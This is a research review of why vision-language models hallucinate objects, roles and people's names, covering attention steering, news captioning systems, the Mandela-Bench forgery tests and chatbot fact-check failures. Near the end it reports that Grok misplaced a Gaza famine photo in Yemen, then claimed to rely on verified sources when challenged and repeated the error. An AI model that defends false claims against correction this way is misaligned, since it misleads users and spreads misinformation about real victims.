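Fang and colleagues then reworded captions to weaken the prior without changing what they described. A model filled the blank in "A man holding a __ at the dinner table" with "corn". When the caption began with "At the dinner table" instead, the model correctly answered "baby". Another caption described "a lone red, __, and black race car", and rewording it changed the answer from "Porsche" to "white". These examples show that wording can change the answer, but not how often it does, because Fang and colleagues selected them.

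Changing the language of a question has a similar effect. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, collected 9,990 items with photographs from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each has one true statement and two that are false but culturally plausible. For a photograph of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, one false statement calls it a ceremonial sword. The researchers counted how often a model that had accepted the true statement also accepted at least one false one:

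| Model | English | Modern Standard Arabic | Arabic dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19% | 30% | 32% |

The extra errors in Arabic must come from how the models handled the language or from faults in the machine translation of the statements, because the photographs were the same in every language.

### Attention to the image

To choose each word, a language model scores every earlier token, whether from the image or the text. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses these weights to combine information from the tokens. Each new word takes part of that total. If a model weighted 500 image tokens and 100 text tokens equally, the image would receive 83% of the weight. After another 100 text tokens, it would receive 71%. Real models do not weight tokens equally, but this is one reason the image might matter less late in a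 long description.

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the image as it wrote about 3,000 object words in 500 captions. They sorted the words into nine equal groups by the average attention score of the image tokens. About 28% of the words in the lowest group named objects that were not in the picture, compared with 9% to 12% in the groups with higher scores.

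This does not show that attention fades as the text grows, a claim for which Jana and colleagues cite earlier work. They measured attention scores before the model converted them to weights, and those scores do not fall merely because the text has more words. A word's position in the caption could also explain the pattern, because LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations tend to come late and Jana and colleagues did not compare words at similar positions.

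Their intervention, called BRACS, is a better test of cause because it changes the attention. While the model writes, a program checks the average image score, h, in 16 of LLaVA-1.5's middle and later layers. If h is below a threshold τ, the program shifts the vector entering that layer by the smallest amount that would bring h back up to τ:

Shift = (τ − h) ÷ ‖g‖² × g

Here g is the direction in which h rises fastest, and ‖g‖ is its length. A small shortfall causes a small shift, and if h is already above τ, the program changes nothing. Jana and colleagues tested this on 500 COCO photographs with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They had the models either pick the most likely word each time or sample at random from the likely ones.

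| Model and choice of words | Captions with a hallucinated object, before → after | Recall of real objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, likeliest word | 47.8% → 40.0% | 78.9% → 77.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, sampling | 56.6% → 47.2% | 73.1% → 74.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, likeliest word | 46.6% → 40.8% | 75.6% → 77.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, sampling | 49.4% → 42.2% | 73.6% → 72.1% |

Hallucinations fell by roughly an eighth to a sixth, while recall changed by less than two points, so the models did not improve simply by mentioning fewer objects. This is evidence that weak attention is one cause of hallucinations, but most of the captions that had errors before still had them.

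A second experiment makes the causal reading less certain. Jana and colleagues applied the correction only to the query, the vector from which the model computes attention for the current word. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell by 1.8 points, compared with 7.8 for the full shift. If increasing attention to the image for that word were enough, changing the query should have produced most of the reduction. Jana and colleagues attribute the difference to the full shift also correcting information the model uses for later words. But the full shift changes other things the layer computes as well, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to attention.

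More attention can also cause a model to invent objects. When the researchers applied the correction at every step, regardless of the score, the model added a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light to its description of a yellow bus. Both models in the study date from 2023, and newer ones may distribute attention differently.

### Learning to add what the image does not show

People who write captions often include things that a viewer could not see, such as the day of the week. In training, a model learns to make each word of the human caption more probable. The usual quantity that training reduces is:

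Loss = −log P(next word | image, supplied text, earlier words)

This formula does not distinguish between words the image supports and words it does not. Suppose 1,000 training captions for photographs of hearings all name a day, 400 of them say "Tuesday", and neither the image nor the supplied text reveals which day it was. The model learns from these captions to name a day, and the loss is lowest when it gives "Tuesday" a probability of 40%. If Tuesday is the most likely day, a model that always picks the most likely word will write "Tuesday" every time and be wrong in 60% of such cases.

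This reasoning is sound, but direct measurements of the effect are scarce. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, once on ordinary captions and once on captions without the unseen details, and then count the inventions. The nearest evidence in Rohrbach and colleagues' work concerns the goal of training rather than the content of the captions. Training for a higher CIDEr score increased hallucination in three of their five captioners. Another captioner was trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Of its captions, 8.2% contained a hallucinated object, compared with 10.7% for a similar captioner with ordinary training.

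A model's training objective therefore affects how much it invents. These captioners were trained on COCO, where people mostly described what they could see, so the experiments cannot show how much worse the problem becomes when the training captions come from newspapers.

### Guessing a person's role

A face does not show what someone does for a living, so a model that infers a job from one has to rely on associations from its training. Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2025), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, showed 420 cropped faces to five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and had them pick from a list of 32 occupations. The models chose "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "business owner" and "criminal" more often for men.

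The models cited clothing and facial expressions as reasons for their answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B linked a pink shirt and hat to being a homemaker. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B linked a turban to being a criminal, while LLaVA-1.5-13B linked a turban to being a homemaker. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B also cited smiling as a reason to call a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. Such explanations are a poor guide to what determined the answers, since the same cue was cited for different labels.

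In a news caption, calling a man a criminal because of his turban would be a wrong-role error with serious consequences. But Desai and colleagues put "criminal" on the list of options and told the models to choose "despite the limited context". Their results show which labels small models favor when they have to guess, but not how often a model would produce such a label without being given it.

Some of the bias seems to arise in the language model. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the effect of gender on answers to questions of the form "Is there a {gender} {occupation} in the photo?" by replacing activations in different layers. In LLaVA-1.5, the effect grew steadily through the language layers and stayed flat through the vision layers. But the language model is not the only source of the bias, since the vision layers accounted for about 30% of the effect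 in LLaVA-1.5 and 44% to 48% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

Models also guess gender from occupation, but they do not always follow the stereotype. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four model architectures on images of workers whose gender was unclear. One model's output mentioned the stereotype that florists are women but still described the florist as a man. For some occupations, the models' middle layers leaned female while most of their answers were male, and no occupation showed the reverse. A caption could therefore call someone "he" because the model generally defaults to men, even when the job is stereotypically female.

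### How far frontier models have come

Most evidence on causes comes from open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal numbers to measure its attention or change its activations. The BRACS results rest on two small models from 2023, and the word-completion and occupation studies used models with no more than 13 billion parameters. The percentages from these studies probably do not apply to the best current systems. In the blue-banana tests, larger versions of the same model favoured the image's colour more often. InternVL2 did so in 58% of cases with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion, and Qwen2-VL did so in 75% with 7 billion and 96% with 72 billion. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that language bias is harder to detect in stronger models when the conflict between words and image is simple.

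Frontier models still make basic visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across groups of closely related prompts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

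Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, a share that depends on the mix of prompts. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong, so the test overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

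Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This would be expected if some details never reached the language model in usable form, because further reasoning cannot recover them. The blue-banana result is evidence against this explanation, but the colour of a banana is much easier to encode than the steam above each of several mugs. The encoder may therefore still cause many of the errors that frontier models make on fine detail. However, *Humanity's First Exam* scores answers to specific questions, so it does not measure how often these models add an absent object or an unsupported role when they write a caption freely.

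## How do news captioning systems choose a name, and why is it often wrong?

A news captioner receives a photograph and an article that may mention a dozen people, and must choose which names to put in the caption. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers moved from filling slots in templates to tuning general vision-language models. The four systems described below take most names from the article and use the picture mainly to choose among them, which explains many of their errors. None of them looks faces up in a collection of labelled portraits.

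### Filling slots from the article

The 2019 system from Biten and colleagues writes a caption in two stages. To prepare the training data, the researchers used spaCy to replace every named entity in the journalists' captions with a tag for its type. "Albert Einstein taught in Princeton University in 1921" became "PERSON taught in ORGANIZATION in DATE". A neural network then learned to write such templates from the image and the article.

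The second stage fills each slot by ranking the article's sentences and taking a name of the right type from the top one. If that sentence names several people, the system uses their names in order of appearance. Biten and colleagues tried ranking the sentences by their similarity to the finished template and by how much attention the network gave each sentence while writing the slot, but neither method compares names with faces.

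For a picture of a Ms. Ford and her husband, Erik Allen Ford, the system wrote "Ford and Ford in their home in Echo Park." A simpler version, which built its templates from the image alone, left a slot unfilled and wrote "Bork left and the Bork Battle in GPE", where GPE is spaCy's tag for a country, state or city.

Even random names greatly improved the scores. A standard captioner with no name-filling stage scored 1.7 on CIDEr. When it wrote templates and a program filled them with random names of the right type from the article, the score rose to 10.0. Ranking the sentences raised it only to 12.2.

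### Attending to faces and text

Tran and colleagues dropped the template in 2020. Their system, *Transform and Tell*, detects up to four faces in the photograph, and a face-recognition network turns each into a vector of 512 numbers. Other networks encode the objects, the image patches and the article. Before writing each token, the captioner weights and combines the parts of all four sources.

The face vectors don't come with names, so the captioner has to learn from its training captions which kinds of vector go with which name. It can do this for Bernie Sanders, whose picture is often in the newspaper, but not for someone in the news for the first time. A newcomer's name has to come from the article, and the face can at most narrow the choice, for instance by suggesting that the person is a woman.

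Attention to faces helped less than better-chosen text. On NYTimes800k, using the passage around the photograph instead of the opening of the article raised the precision of people's names from 29.7% to 35.4%. Adding attention to faces then raised it to 36.5%.

To find out what the picture contributes, Zhang and Wan (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Vision Features in News Image Captioning*, retrained a version of *Transform and Tell* without its separate face and object encoders. In one test they covered every detected person with a blank region, in both the training and the test images. The table shows the recall of people's names that occur in the supplied text, for photographs with people in them:

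| Dataset | Article only | Article and image with people covered | Article and full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodNews | 43.6% | 46.5% | 47.4% |
| NYTimes800k | 44.3% | 47.1% | 49.6% |

Covering the people in the images left about three quarters of the image's benefit on GoodNews and just over half on NYTimes800k. Zhang and Wan suggest that a model can still detect that people are present, which may be enough to make it write a name from the article. The uncovered image adds a little more benefit, but that could come from a person's apparent age, sex or clothing as well as from recognising a face.

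Writing names token by token also introduces spelling mistakes. For an article about the artist Theresa Chromati, whose surname was not in the training data, most versions of *Transform and Tell* that found her name wrote "Theresa Cromati", and one wrote "Theresa Nemati". A template system would have copied the name intact. Another version of *Transform and Tell* attributed a painting to "Nina Arianda", the name of an actress. Its older text encoder skips words outside a fixed vocabulary, so the surname may never have reached the captioner.

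### Predicting which parts a caption needs

Journalism manuals advise that a caption should cover who, when, where, what, why and how. Yang, Karaman and colleagues (2021), in *Journalistic Guidelines Aware News Image Captioning*, built this advice into a system called JoGANIC. It works with five components: who, when, where, context (which counts as present if the caption has a verb) and a miscellaneous group for other named entities. JoGANIC first estimates the probability α that the caption needs each component. The last layer of the network has a separate block for each one, and the system averages their outputs:

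Combined output = (α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + α₃u₃ + α₄u₄ + α₅u₅) ÷ 5

Here u₁ to u₅ are the outputs of the five blocks. A high probability for "who" therefore gives more weight to the block that specialises in people and organisations. JoGANIC also reads up to about 1,000 tokens of the article. It represents names with vectors learned from Wikipedia, but Wikipedia lacks about 40% of the named entities in the two datasets.

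This design helps the system decide what kind of information to include. The main difficulty is choosing the right name, and knowing that a caption needs one helps little with that. On GoodNews, when JoGANIC included a "who" in a caption, the reference caption also had one 96% of the time. Since 93% of all the reference captions have a "who", a system that always included one would do almost as well. Only 27% of the named entities in JoGANIC's captions matched the reference. When Yang and colleagues told the system which components the journalist had used, that share rose by less than two points, to 28.6%.

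It can also put people's names in captions that don't need them. One NYTimes800k photograph shows the outside of a renovated museum, and the reference caption names only the building. Several versions of JoGANIC added the architect, Mr. Pedersen, or his wife. Yang and colleagues think this is because people's names are the most common kind of "who" in the training captions.

### Tuning a vision-language model on entities

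General vision-language models can process much longer articles, but without further training they include few names in their captions. In *EAMA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested three such models, then trained one of them, InstructBLIP, on captioning and two other tasks.

In the sentence task, the model receives the photograph and one sentence from the article, and predicts whether the sentence contains entities related to the image. The correct answer is "yes" if the sentence shares a name with the journalist's caption. Entities that can't be visible, such as dates, don't count. In the entity task, the model receives a list of the names in the text and selects the ones the journalist used in the caption. For a photograph of the tennis player Novak Djokovic, the correct names are Djokovic, Wimbledon and ATP, the body that runs the men's tour.

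To write a new caption, EAMA first selects sentences and names from the whole article. It then adds them to the usual text, with the names after the phrase "The possible related entities are:". If it selects a wrong name, that name reaches the captioning step already labelled as relevant.

The training answers come from matching words in captions, so the two tasks mostly teach the model which names journalists tend to use, including names like the ATP that refer to things a photograph can't show. The tasks made little difference to the entity scores. On NYTimes800k, ordinary training of the full model on captions gave 29.2% precision and 31.3% recall. Adding the two tasks left precision almost unchanged and raised recall to 31.5%. Supplying the selected sentences and names as well raised precision to 29.8% and recall to 32.2%.

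EAMA did nearly as well on named entities absent from its training data, with a precision of 29.7% and a recall of 28.2%. This suggests that it copies many names from the article. If it depended mainly on faces learned from training captions, it should have done much worse on new names.

### When the right name is missing

A system that copies names from the article can't correctly name the person in the picture if the article doesn't mention them. Zhang and Wan found that only 39% of the named entities in GoodNews captions also occur in the article, compared with 65% in NYTimes800k. These figures are somewhat too low, because "Sanders" in a caption isn't counted as a match for "Bernie Sanders" in the article.

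Some names are in the article but never reach the captioner, because it receives only part of the text. *Focus! Relevant and Sufficient Context Selection for News Image Captioning* (2022) describes the usual limits as the first 500 words for GoodNews and 512 tokens around the photograph for NYTimes800k. With such limits, the share of caption entities in the supplied text falls to 36% for GoodNews and 51% for NYTimes800k. On GoodNews, the version of *Transform and Tell* that Zhang and Wan tested reproduced 39% of the entities in its supplied text but only 7% of those missing from it.

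The theatre photograph that You and colleagues use as an example shows Ruth Wilson and Jake Gyllenhaal in the play "Constellations", but the accompanying article never mentions Wilson. *Transform and Tell* captioned it "Jake and Franco in 'Burn This.'" The 2023 captioner by Kalarani and colleagues wrote "Alle and Jake in 'Burn This.'" Both captions correctly include "Jake" but give a wrong name for Wilson. They also name the wrong play, perhaps because the article is mainly about "Burn This".

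Another published caption makes a similar error with the still from *The Bridges of Madison County* for which Kalarani's captioner invented "Francesca Kincaid". It identifies Clint Eastwood as Robert James Waller, who wrote the novel, and Meryl Streep as Waller's daughter. An article about Waller would mention him far more often than either actor. Once the caption includes his name, it still needs a description of the woman beside him, and news captions often use "with his daughter".

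### When several names compete

Giving a captioner more text gives it more correct names to choose from, but also more wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave their fully trained InstructBLIP whole NYTimes800k articles instead of the passage around the photograph, entity precision fell from 29.2% to 27.7% and recall from 31.3% to 30.0%. The CIDEr score rose slightly, so anyone using only that score would have concluded that the captions had improved.

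Selecting the right text helps only up to a point. The researchers also used the journalist's caption to pick out the relevant sentences and names in advance, which is impossible in practice because the caption doesn't exist yet. Even then, precision was only 35.7% and recall 37.1%.

Sports photographs are especially hard, because two teams can supply dozens of plausible names. One picture shows Julie Ertz of the United States and Lucy Bronze of England at the SheBelieves Cup, a tournament held in March 2019. It accompanied an article about that summer's Women's World Cup, which mentions both players. The tuned models wrote:

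| Model | Players named | Match |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Tobin Heath and Amandine Henry | Not specified |
| LLaVA-1.5 | "Marie-Caroline Bronze" of France and Alex Morgan | A quarterfinal |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Wendie Renard and Megan Rapinoe | Not specified |
| EAMA | Lucy Bronze and Crystal Dunn | A World Cup quarterfinal |

EAMA came closest, naming one player correctly but getting the opponent and the match wrong. LLaVA-1.5 got Bronze's surname right but gave her the wrong first name and wrongly placed her on the French team.

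Captioning systems tend to favor the most prominent names in an article. An article about the first Democratic debate of 2019 opens by naming Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker, Amy Klobuchar and Julián Castro. The reference caption for its photograph names only Warren and Castro, who "spoke after the debate in Miami on Wednesday." EAMA listed all four candidates "from left" and placed them at the debate itself. It probably copied the names from the opening paragraph.

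Captioning systems are also more likely to choose names and scenes that were frequent in training. Tran and colleagues note that many training photographs of Sanders showed him at rallies. For a picture of Sanders outside a Canadian pharmacy, four of their nine model versions placed him at a rally, and one of those put the rally in the Bronx. Yang and colleagues warn that captioners may favour frequent names, and recommend that people edit the captions before using them.

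### When a role goes with the wrong name

A captioner can get a name right and still misstate the person's job or relationships. This happens in the 2019 template system because words such as "nominee" and "leader" are not named entities, so the first stage writes them into the template before the second stage chooses a name. The system called Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, "the Supreme Court director" and Ismail Haniya, who led the Hamas government in Gaza, "the Hamas speaker".

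Later systems write the name and the role in one pass, so the role can depend on the name. But they can still take the name from one sentence and the role from another. One version of *Transform and Tell* wrote that Sanders, outside the pharmacy, "spoke about his son, Hunter, 22." Sanders has no son called Hunter. The article is about a bus trip with people who have diabetes, so the detail may be about a passenger's family. Another version called his wife Ann, but he is married to Jane Sanders.

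JoGANIC made a similar mistake with the museum. According to the article, Mr. Pedersen designed a new addition and Ms. Pedersen initiated the project. One version of the system wrote that the museum was "designed by Mr. Pedersen and his wife, Ms. Pedersen." The names and the marriage are correct, but the caption wrongly calls her a designer and credits the couple with the 1743 building instead of the addition.

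When a captioning system chooses the wrong name, it can also add the wrongly named person's real title. For example, two systems misidentified Moxie Marlinspike as Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook.

### What the scores since 2019 show

Entity precision and recall on GoodNews have both risen more than threefold since 2019. Zhang and colleagues also report that the reference captions contain 3.43 named entities on average, which makes it possible to estimate how many entities per caption match the reference and how many do not:

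Matching entities = recall × 3.43

Other entities = matching entities ÷ precision − matching entities

| System | Year | Precision | Recall | Matching entities per caption | Other entities per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biten and colleagues | 2019 | 8.23% | 6.06% | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| *Transform and Tell* | 2020 | 22.20% | 18.70% | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| JoGANIC | 2021 | 26.87% | 22.05% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
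| Kalarani and colleagues | 2023 | 24.37% | 20.09% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 2024 | 30.19% | 26.57% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| EAMA | 2024 | 27.58% | 28.92% | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The last two columns are estimates that assume every evaluation counted entities in the same way. They suggest that newer systems include more of the names the journalist used, but no fewer names that the journalist didn't use. EAMA's captions contain about five times as many matching entities as the 2019 captions, but also slightly more that do not match. The LLaVA model that Xu and colleagues tuned had higher precision than EAMA and lower recall. MERGE, which does look people up, has since passed both.

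Entities that do not match are not necessarily invented, and the 2019 scores depend heavily on how strictly names have to match. Biten and colleagues reported a precision of 9.2% for the attention-based version of their system when names had to match exactly, and 21.2% when part of a name was enough. The 8.23% in the table comes from Tran and colleagues' re-evaluation of the other version, for which the original paper reports a precision of 8.17% and a recall of 7.23%.

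A system can also raise its recall score by naming everyone in the opening paragraph, even if some of those people are not in the picture. In EAMA's caption for the debate photograph, three of seven entities match exactly if "Democratic" counts as an entity, so precision is 43%. Recall is 75%, and would have been 100% if EAMA had included the accent in "Julián".

A system can score higher than people on CIDEr without writing better captions. Biten and colleagues gave two people 20 images with their articles and asked them to write captions. Their average CIDEr score was 39.6, while EAMA scored 87.7 on the full test set. The human sample is tiny, and EAMA also had an advantage because it had learned the newspaper's wording from 100,000 examples.

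Human ratings can miss wrong names as well, because a rater who doesn't recognise the person in a photograph is unlikely to notice that the name is wrong. Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate captions for 200 photographs from 1 to 4 on how well they described the image. The full version of JoGANIC averaged 2.86, and the journalists' captions averaged 2.96.

### Too many names or none

A user can tell a vision-language model to include people's names in its caption. This may prevent a needlessly vague caption if the article says who is in the picture, but the instruction itself doesn't identify anyone. It also rules out a description such as "an actress", even when the model has no basis for anything more specific. To follow the instruction for the "Constellations" photograph, a model has to recognise Ruth Wilson from its training or give her the wrong name.

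Training on news captions also pushes models to include names, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. EAMA's prompt asks only for an "informative and brief" caption, but the model has learned from captions full of names. Before this kind of training, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 1.22 named entities per GoodNews caption, about a third as many as the journalists.

Some captions make the opposite error and name nobody when they should. One photograph in You and colleagues' paper shows three people called Chloe, Luke and Jason in "Tap World". Both *Transform and Tell* and Kalarani's captioner captioned it "A scene from 'Tap World.'" This is true but omits the names, which a reader would most want to know. An editor who knows the names can easily add them, whereas a wrong name may go unnoticed.

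A caption without names is sometimes right. About a third of the captions in NYTimes800k name no one, including the caption for a photograph of a nursery teacher. Several versions of the model in *Transform and Tell* gave the teacher someone else's name, Ms. Takato. A version that used the text around the photograph wrote "A day care center in Tokyo," which is vague but does not misidentify the teacher.

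Captions that leave out names can also be wrong. Without news training, LLaVA-1.5 described the picture of Ertz and Bronze without naming them, but it said the two players were "from the United States and France", which is wrong for Bronze.

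## Why does a model name a person who is not there?

The news captioning systems of 2019 to 2024 took most of their names from an accompanying article. People who ask a chatbot about a photograph often supply no article, so any name in the answer must come from the picture, the model's training or a web search. The model may then recognise a famous scene and name the people who belong in it instead of those who are visible. This naming from memory works much like a language prior, except that the expected answer is triggered by the picture rather than the wording.

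### Famous pictures with one face changed

*Mandela-Bench* tests naming from memory with altered copies of famous images, including historical and sports photographs, film stills and paintings. It contains 1,507 edited versions of 474 originals, made with the image editor GPT Image 2. In 1,359 of these, the edit contradicts one checkable fact. For example, one puts George Orwell, who died in 1950, among the photographers at the 1986 World Cup final. The other 148 are controls whose edits contradict nothing, such as one that puts an unnamed face in the same spot. Two programs that look for traces of editing in the pixels did little better than chance, so a model has to rely mainly on what it knows about the scene.

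In 132 of the edited images, the researchers replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one that belongs to no real person. They kept a new face only if a face-recognition program rated it as unlike the original. They then asked 36 models who was in each picture, and told them to say so if they could not identify someone. Kimi-K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, named the erased person in 72.7% of its responses, the highest rate. The newer Kimi-K3 did so in 62.1%. Six models named the erased person in at least half of the pictures.

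The researchers also asked only whether each image was real or fake. Many models volunteered the name anyway:

| Model | Names the erased person when asked who is shown | Names them when asked if the image is real | Names them and calls the image real | Calls the image fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68% | 74% | 33% | 53% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73% | 57% | 45% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 62% | 52% | 37% | 30% |
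| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58% | 58% | 54% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 | 39% | 24% | 20% | 17% |

A model that names the erased person may be using its memory correctly, for example when it writes that a picture is fake because the man lifting the trophy should be Diego Maradona. Gemini-3.8-Flash volunteered the erased person's name most often, but called the image real in fewer than half of those answers. When Qwen3-VL-235B gave the name, it nearly always called the image real. Half of the 36 models both named the erased person and called the image real on at least a quarter of the pictures. GPT-5.6's low naming rates partly reflect caution, since for 42% of the pictures it replied that it could not identify someone.

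Models detected a change more often when the new face was also famous. Kimi-K3 labeled 71% of those pictures fake, compared with 30% when the new face was synthetic. A second celebrity gives the model a name that clashes with the scene, but when the new face is a stranger's, the model has to detect that someone is missing. The celebrity edits also changed more of each picture, but after the researchers controlled for this, the gap remained in nearly all the models they checked.

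Inferring a person's name from the scene is usually sensible. If 999 of every 1,000 copies of a famous photograph are unaltered, a model that ignores the face and gives the expected name will be right 99.9% of the time. The rates above apply only to altered pictures and do not show how often models misname people in ordinary photographs.

The edits also changed only the face, leaving the erased person's body, clothes and posture in the picture. A footballer's build and shirt may be enough to suggest a name. The name still has to come from what the model learned in training, but these details could prompt it without the rest of the composition.

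### Seeing the wrong face and accepting the picture

To test whether models could see the change, the researchers cropped each picture to the face and asked, "Is this [name]?", once with the original face and once with the replacement. Kimi-K3 answered both questions correctly for 55 of 119 pairs, but still judged the full edited picture authentic for 35 of those 55 (63.6%). Gemini-3.8-Flash answered both correctly for 81 pairs and judged the full edited picture authentic for 24 of them (30%). GPT-5.6 answered both correctly for only four pairs, because it declines to identify people from isolated faces.

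Kimi-K3 accepted 63.6% of the 55 forged pictures as genuine, but it did not give a wrong name each time. It named the erased person for only 17 of the 55, so it must have accepted at least 18 without giving that name.

Kimi-K3's answers about one edited picture show both errors. The original is the 1948 photograph of US president Harry Truman holding up a newspaper that wrongly reported his defeat. The edited version replaces his face with that of a man who does not exist. When the researchers asked who was in the edited version, Kimi-K3 listed Truman as the central figure. When they showed it only the face, it answered that this was not Truman. When they asked whether the picture was real, it called the photograph genuine and explained the different face by making up a job for the man, writing that he was not Truman but "likely a broadcaster or commentator".

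The test with isolated faces is easier than judging the full picture because it supplies the name and removes everything else the model might attend to. A model that can reject a face on a blank background may not have examined that face closely when it was a small part of a busy scene. *Mandela-Bench* therefore shows that many of these models can tell the faces apart, but not that they did so each time they accepted a forgery.

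### Does recognising the scene cause the error?

A model might accept a forgery because it doesn't know the relevant fact, or because recognising the scene stops it from checking. To separate these explanations, the researchers used 145 different forgeries in which the inserted person stands away from the main figure, so they could crop out the famous part of the picture without touching the edit. They also wrote captions giving the true event and date. All the models had instructions to check whether the people, event and era were consistent with known facts.

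The table gives Kimi-K3's results. The last column is the share of forgeries that the model called fake and in which it correctly identified the inserted person, whether or not it explained why that person could not have been there.

| What the model received | Forgeries called fake | Originals called real | Inserted person identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 36% | 93% | 3% |
| Full picture and caption | 27% | 96% | 2% |
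| Crop | 83% | 57% | 12% |
| Crop and caption | 63% | 87% | 8% |

When Kimi-K3 saw only the crop, it wrongly flagged 43% of the originals as forgeries. Adding the caption removed most of those false alarms, and the model still caught far more forgeries than it did with the full picture. If it had missed forgeries in the full picture only because it lacked the event and date, the caption should have helped there too, but it did not. The same pattern held for the 21 models that recognised at least half of the images and caught at least a tenth of the forgeries. Adding the caption to the full picture helped none of them explain more than two extra forgeries, but all 21 explained more with the crop and caption than with the full picture alone.

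This is good evidence that the whole picture makes checking harder, but weaker evidence that recognition is the reason, because cropping also leaves fewer people to examine and makes the inserted person a larger part of the image. The researchers note that models that recognised fewer than half of the images gained almost nothing from cropping. But most of those models could explain almost no forgeries in either version, so they had little chance to show a gain. A better test would give the model both the full picture and an enlarged copy of the edited region. If the model still missed the inserted person, a lack of visual detail would probably not be the cause.

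The evidence that models know the relevant facts is also mixed. The researchers asked questions without showing a picture, such as whether Orwell could have been present at the 1986 final. Kimi-K3, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 correctly ruled this out in 80% to 84% of cases. However, the right answer was always "no", so a model could score well just by tending to give that answer. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, scored 100% on these questions but correctly explained none of the forgeries involving people.

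Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 36 models under test, judged whether each explanation identified the inserted person. On 206 answers that the researchers graded by hand, it agreed with them 95% of the time about whether an explanation was good enough. When their grades differed, the judge's was usually lower. An error rate of about 5% matters when the effects are small. Given the crop with a caption instead of the full picture, Kimi-K3 explained only seven more of the 145 forgeries, and GPT-5.6 only three more. Judging errors could produce a gain in all 21 models only if the judge graded answers about crops more generously. That is possible, since a crop leaves less doubt about which person an answer means. The judge did not affect the counts of pictures called real or fake, because those came from the first word of each response.

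The crop experiment also tests for a different mistake from the one in the Truman example: failing to notice an extra person, rather than naming someone whose face has been erased. Both results fit the same explanation, but the researchers did not directly test whether hiding the famous composition would stop a model from naming an erased person.

All of these images are famous, whereas most news photographs are new when people first ask about them. A model can't have learned in training who is in a picture taken yesterday, but it can mistake that picture for an older one that looks similar.

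### Chatbots asked about news photographs

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AI companies were not advertising their image tools for fact-checking, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. People use chatbots for this anyway. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested several on fake content and false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some of the errors did not involve images, and the charity chose difficult material, so the count does not measure how often chatbots get ordinary photographs wrong.

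In one test, most of the chatbots treated an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin with a broken window as real. The picture spread after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a plane. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* points out that it does not match real photographs of the damage. A chatbot that looked up the story would have found that the incident happened, which may have made the fake more convincing. Chatbots also gave wrong answers about footage linked to Iran and Israel. Some later corrected their answers, but others gave false information even after Full Fact had published its findings. An earlier Full Fact investigation, reported in The Independent's *Fact check*, found similar errors in Google Lens's AI summaries of images.

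The best-documented cases of a wrong name involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP photographed Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in Gaza City. When users asked where the picture came from, Grok answered that it showed a Yemeni child in 2018, according to The Sun Malaysia's *AI chatbot Grok misidentifies Gaza famine photo as Yemen*. Samaa TV reports that Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, who died that year. When users challenged this, Grok replied that it relied on verified sources, and it later repeated the claim.

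Because of the error, people accused the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation when he posted the picture, even though he had described it correctly (Bangkok Post, *Grok image checks mislocate photos*, 2025).

Grok's error over this photograph can be explained without ideological bias. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral AI, also placed the photograph in Yemen, according to The Sun Malaysia. Both models may have learned to associate pictures of starving children with Yemen. Le Chat could also have found posts that repeated Grok's answer, which had spread widely by then. Grok may still have strong biases in line with Musk's ideology, as Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, has said (Al-Monitor, 2025).

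Grok made the same mistake with other pictures from Gaza. It said another of al-Qattaa's photographs, from July 2025, was from Yemen in 2016. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, reports that Grok gave the same wrong place and year for Jehad Alshrafi's Associated Press pictures of a malnourished child.

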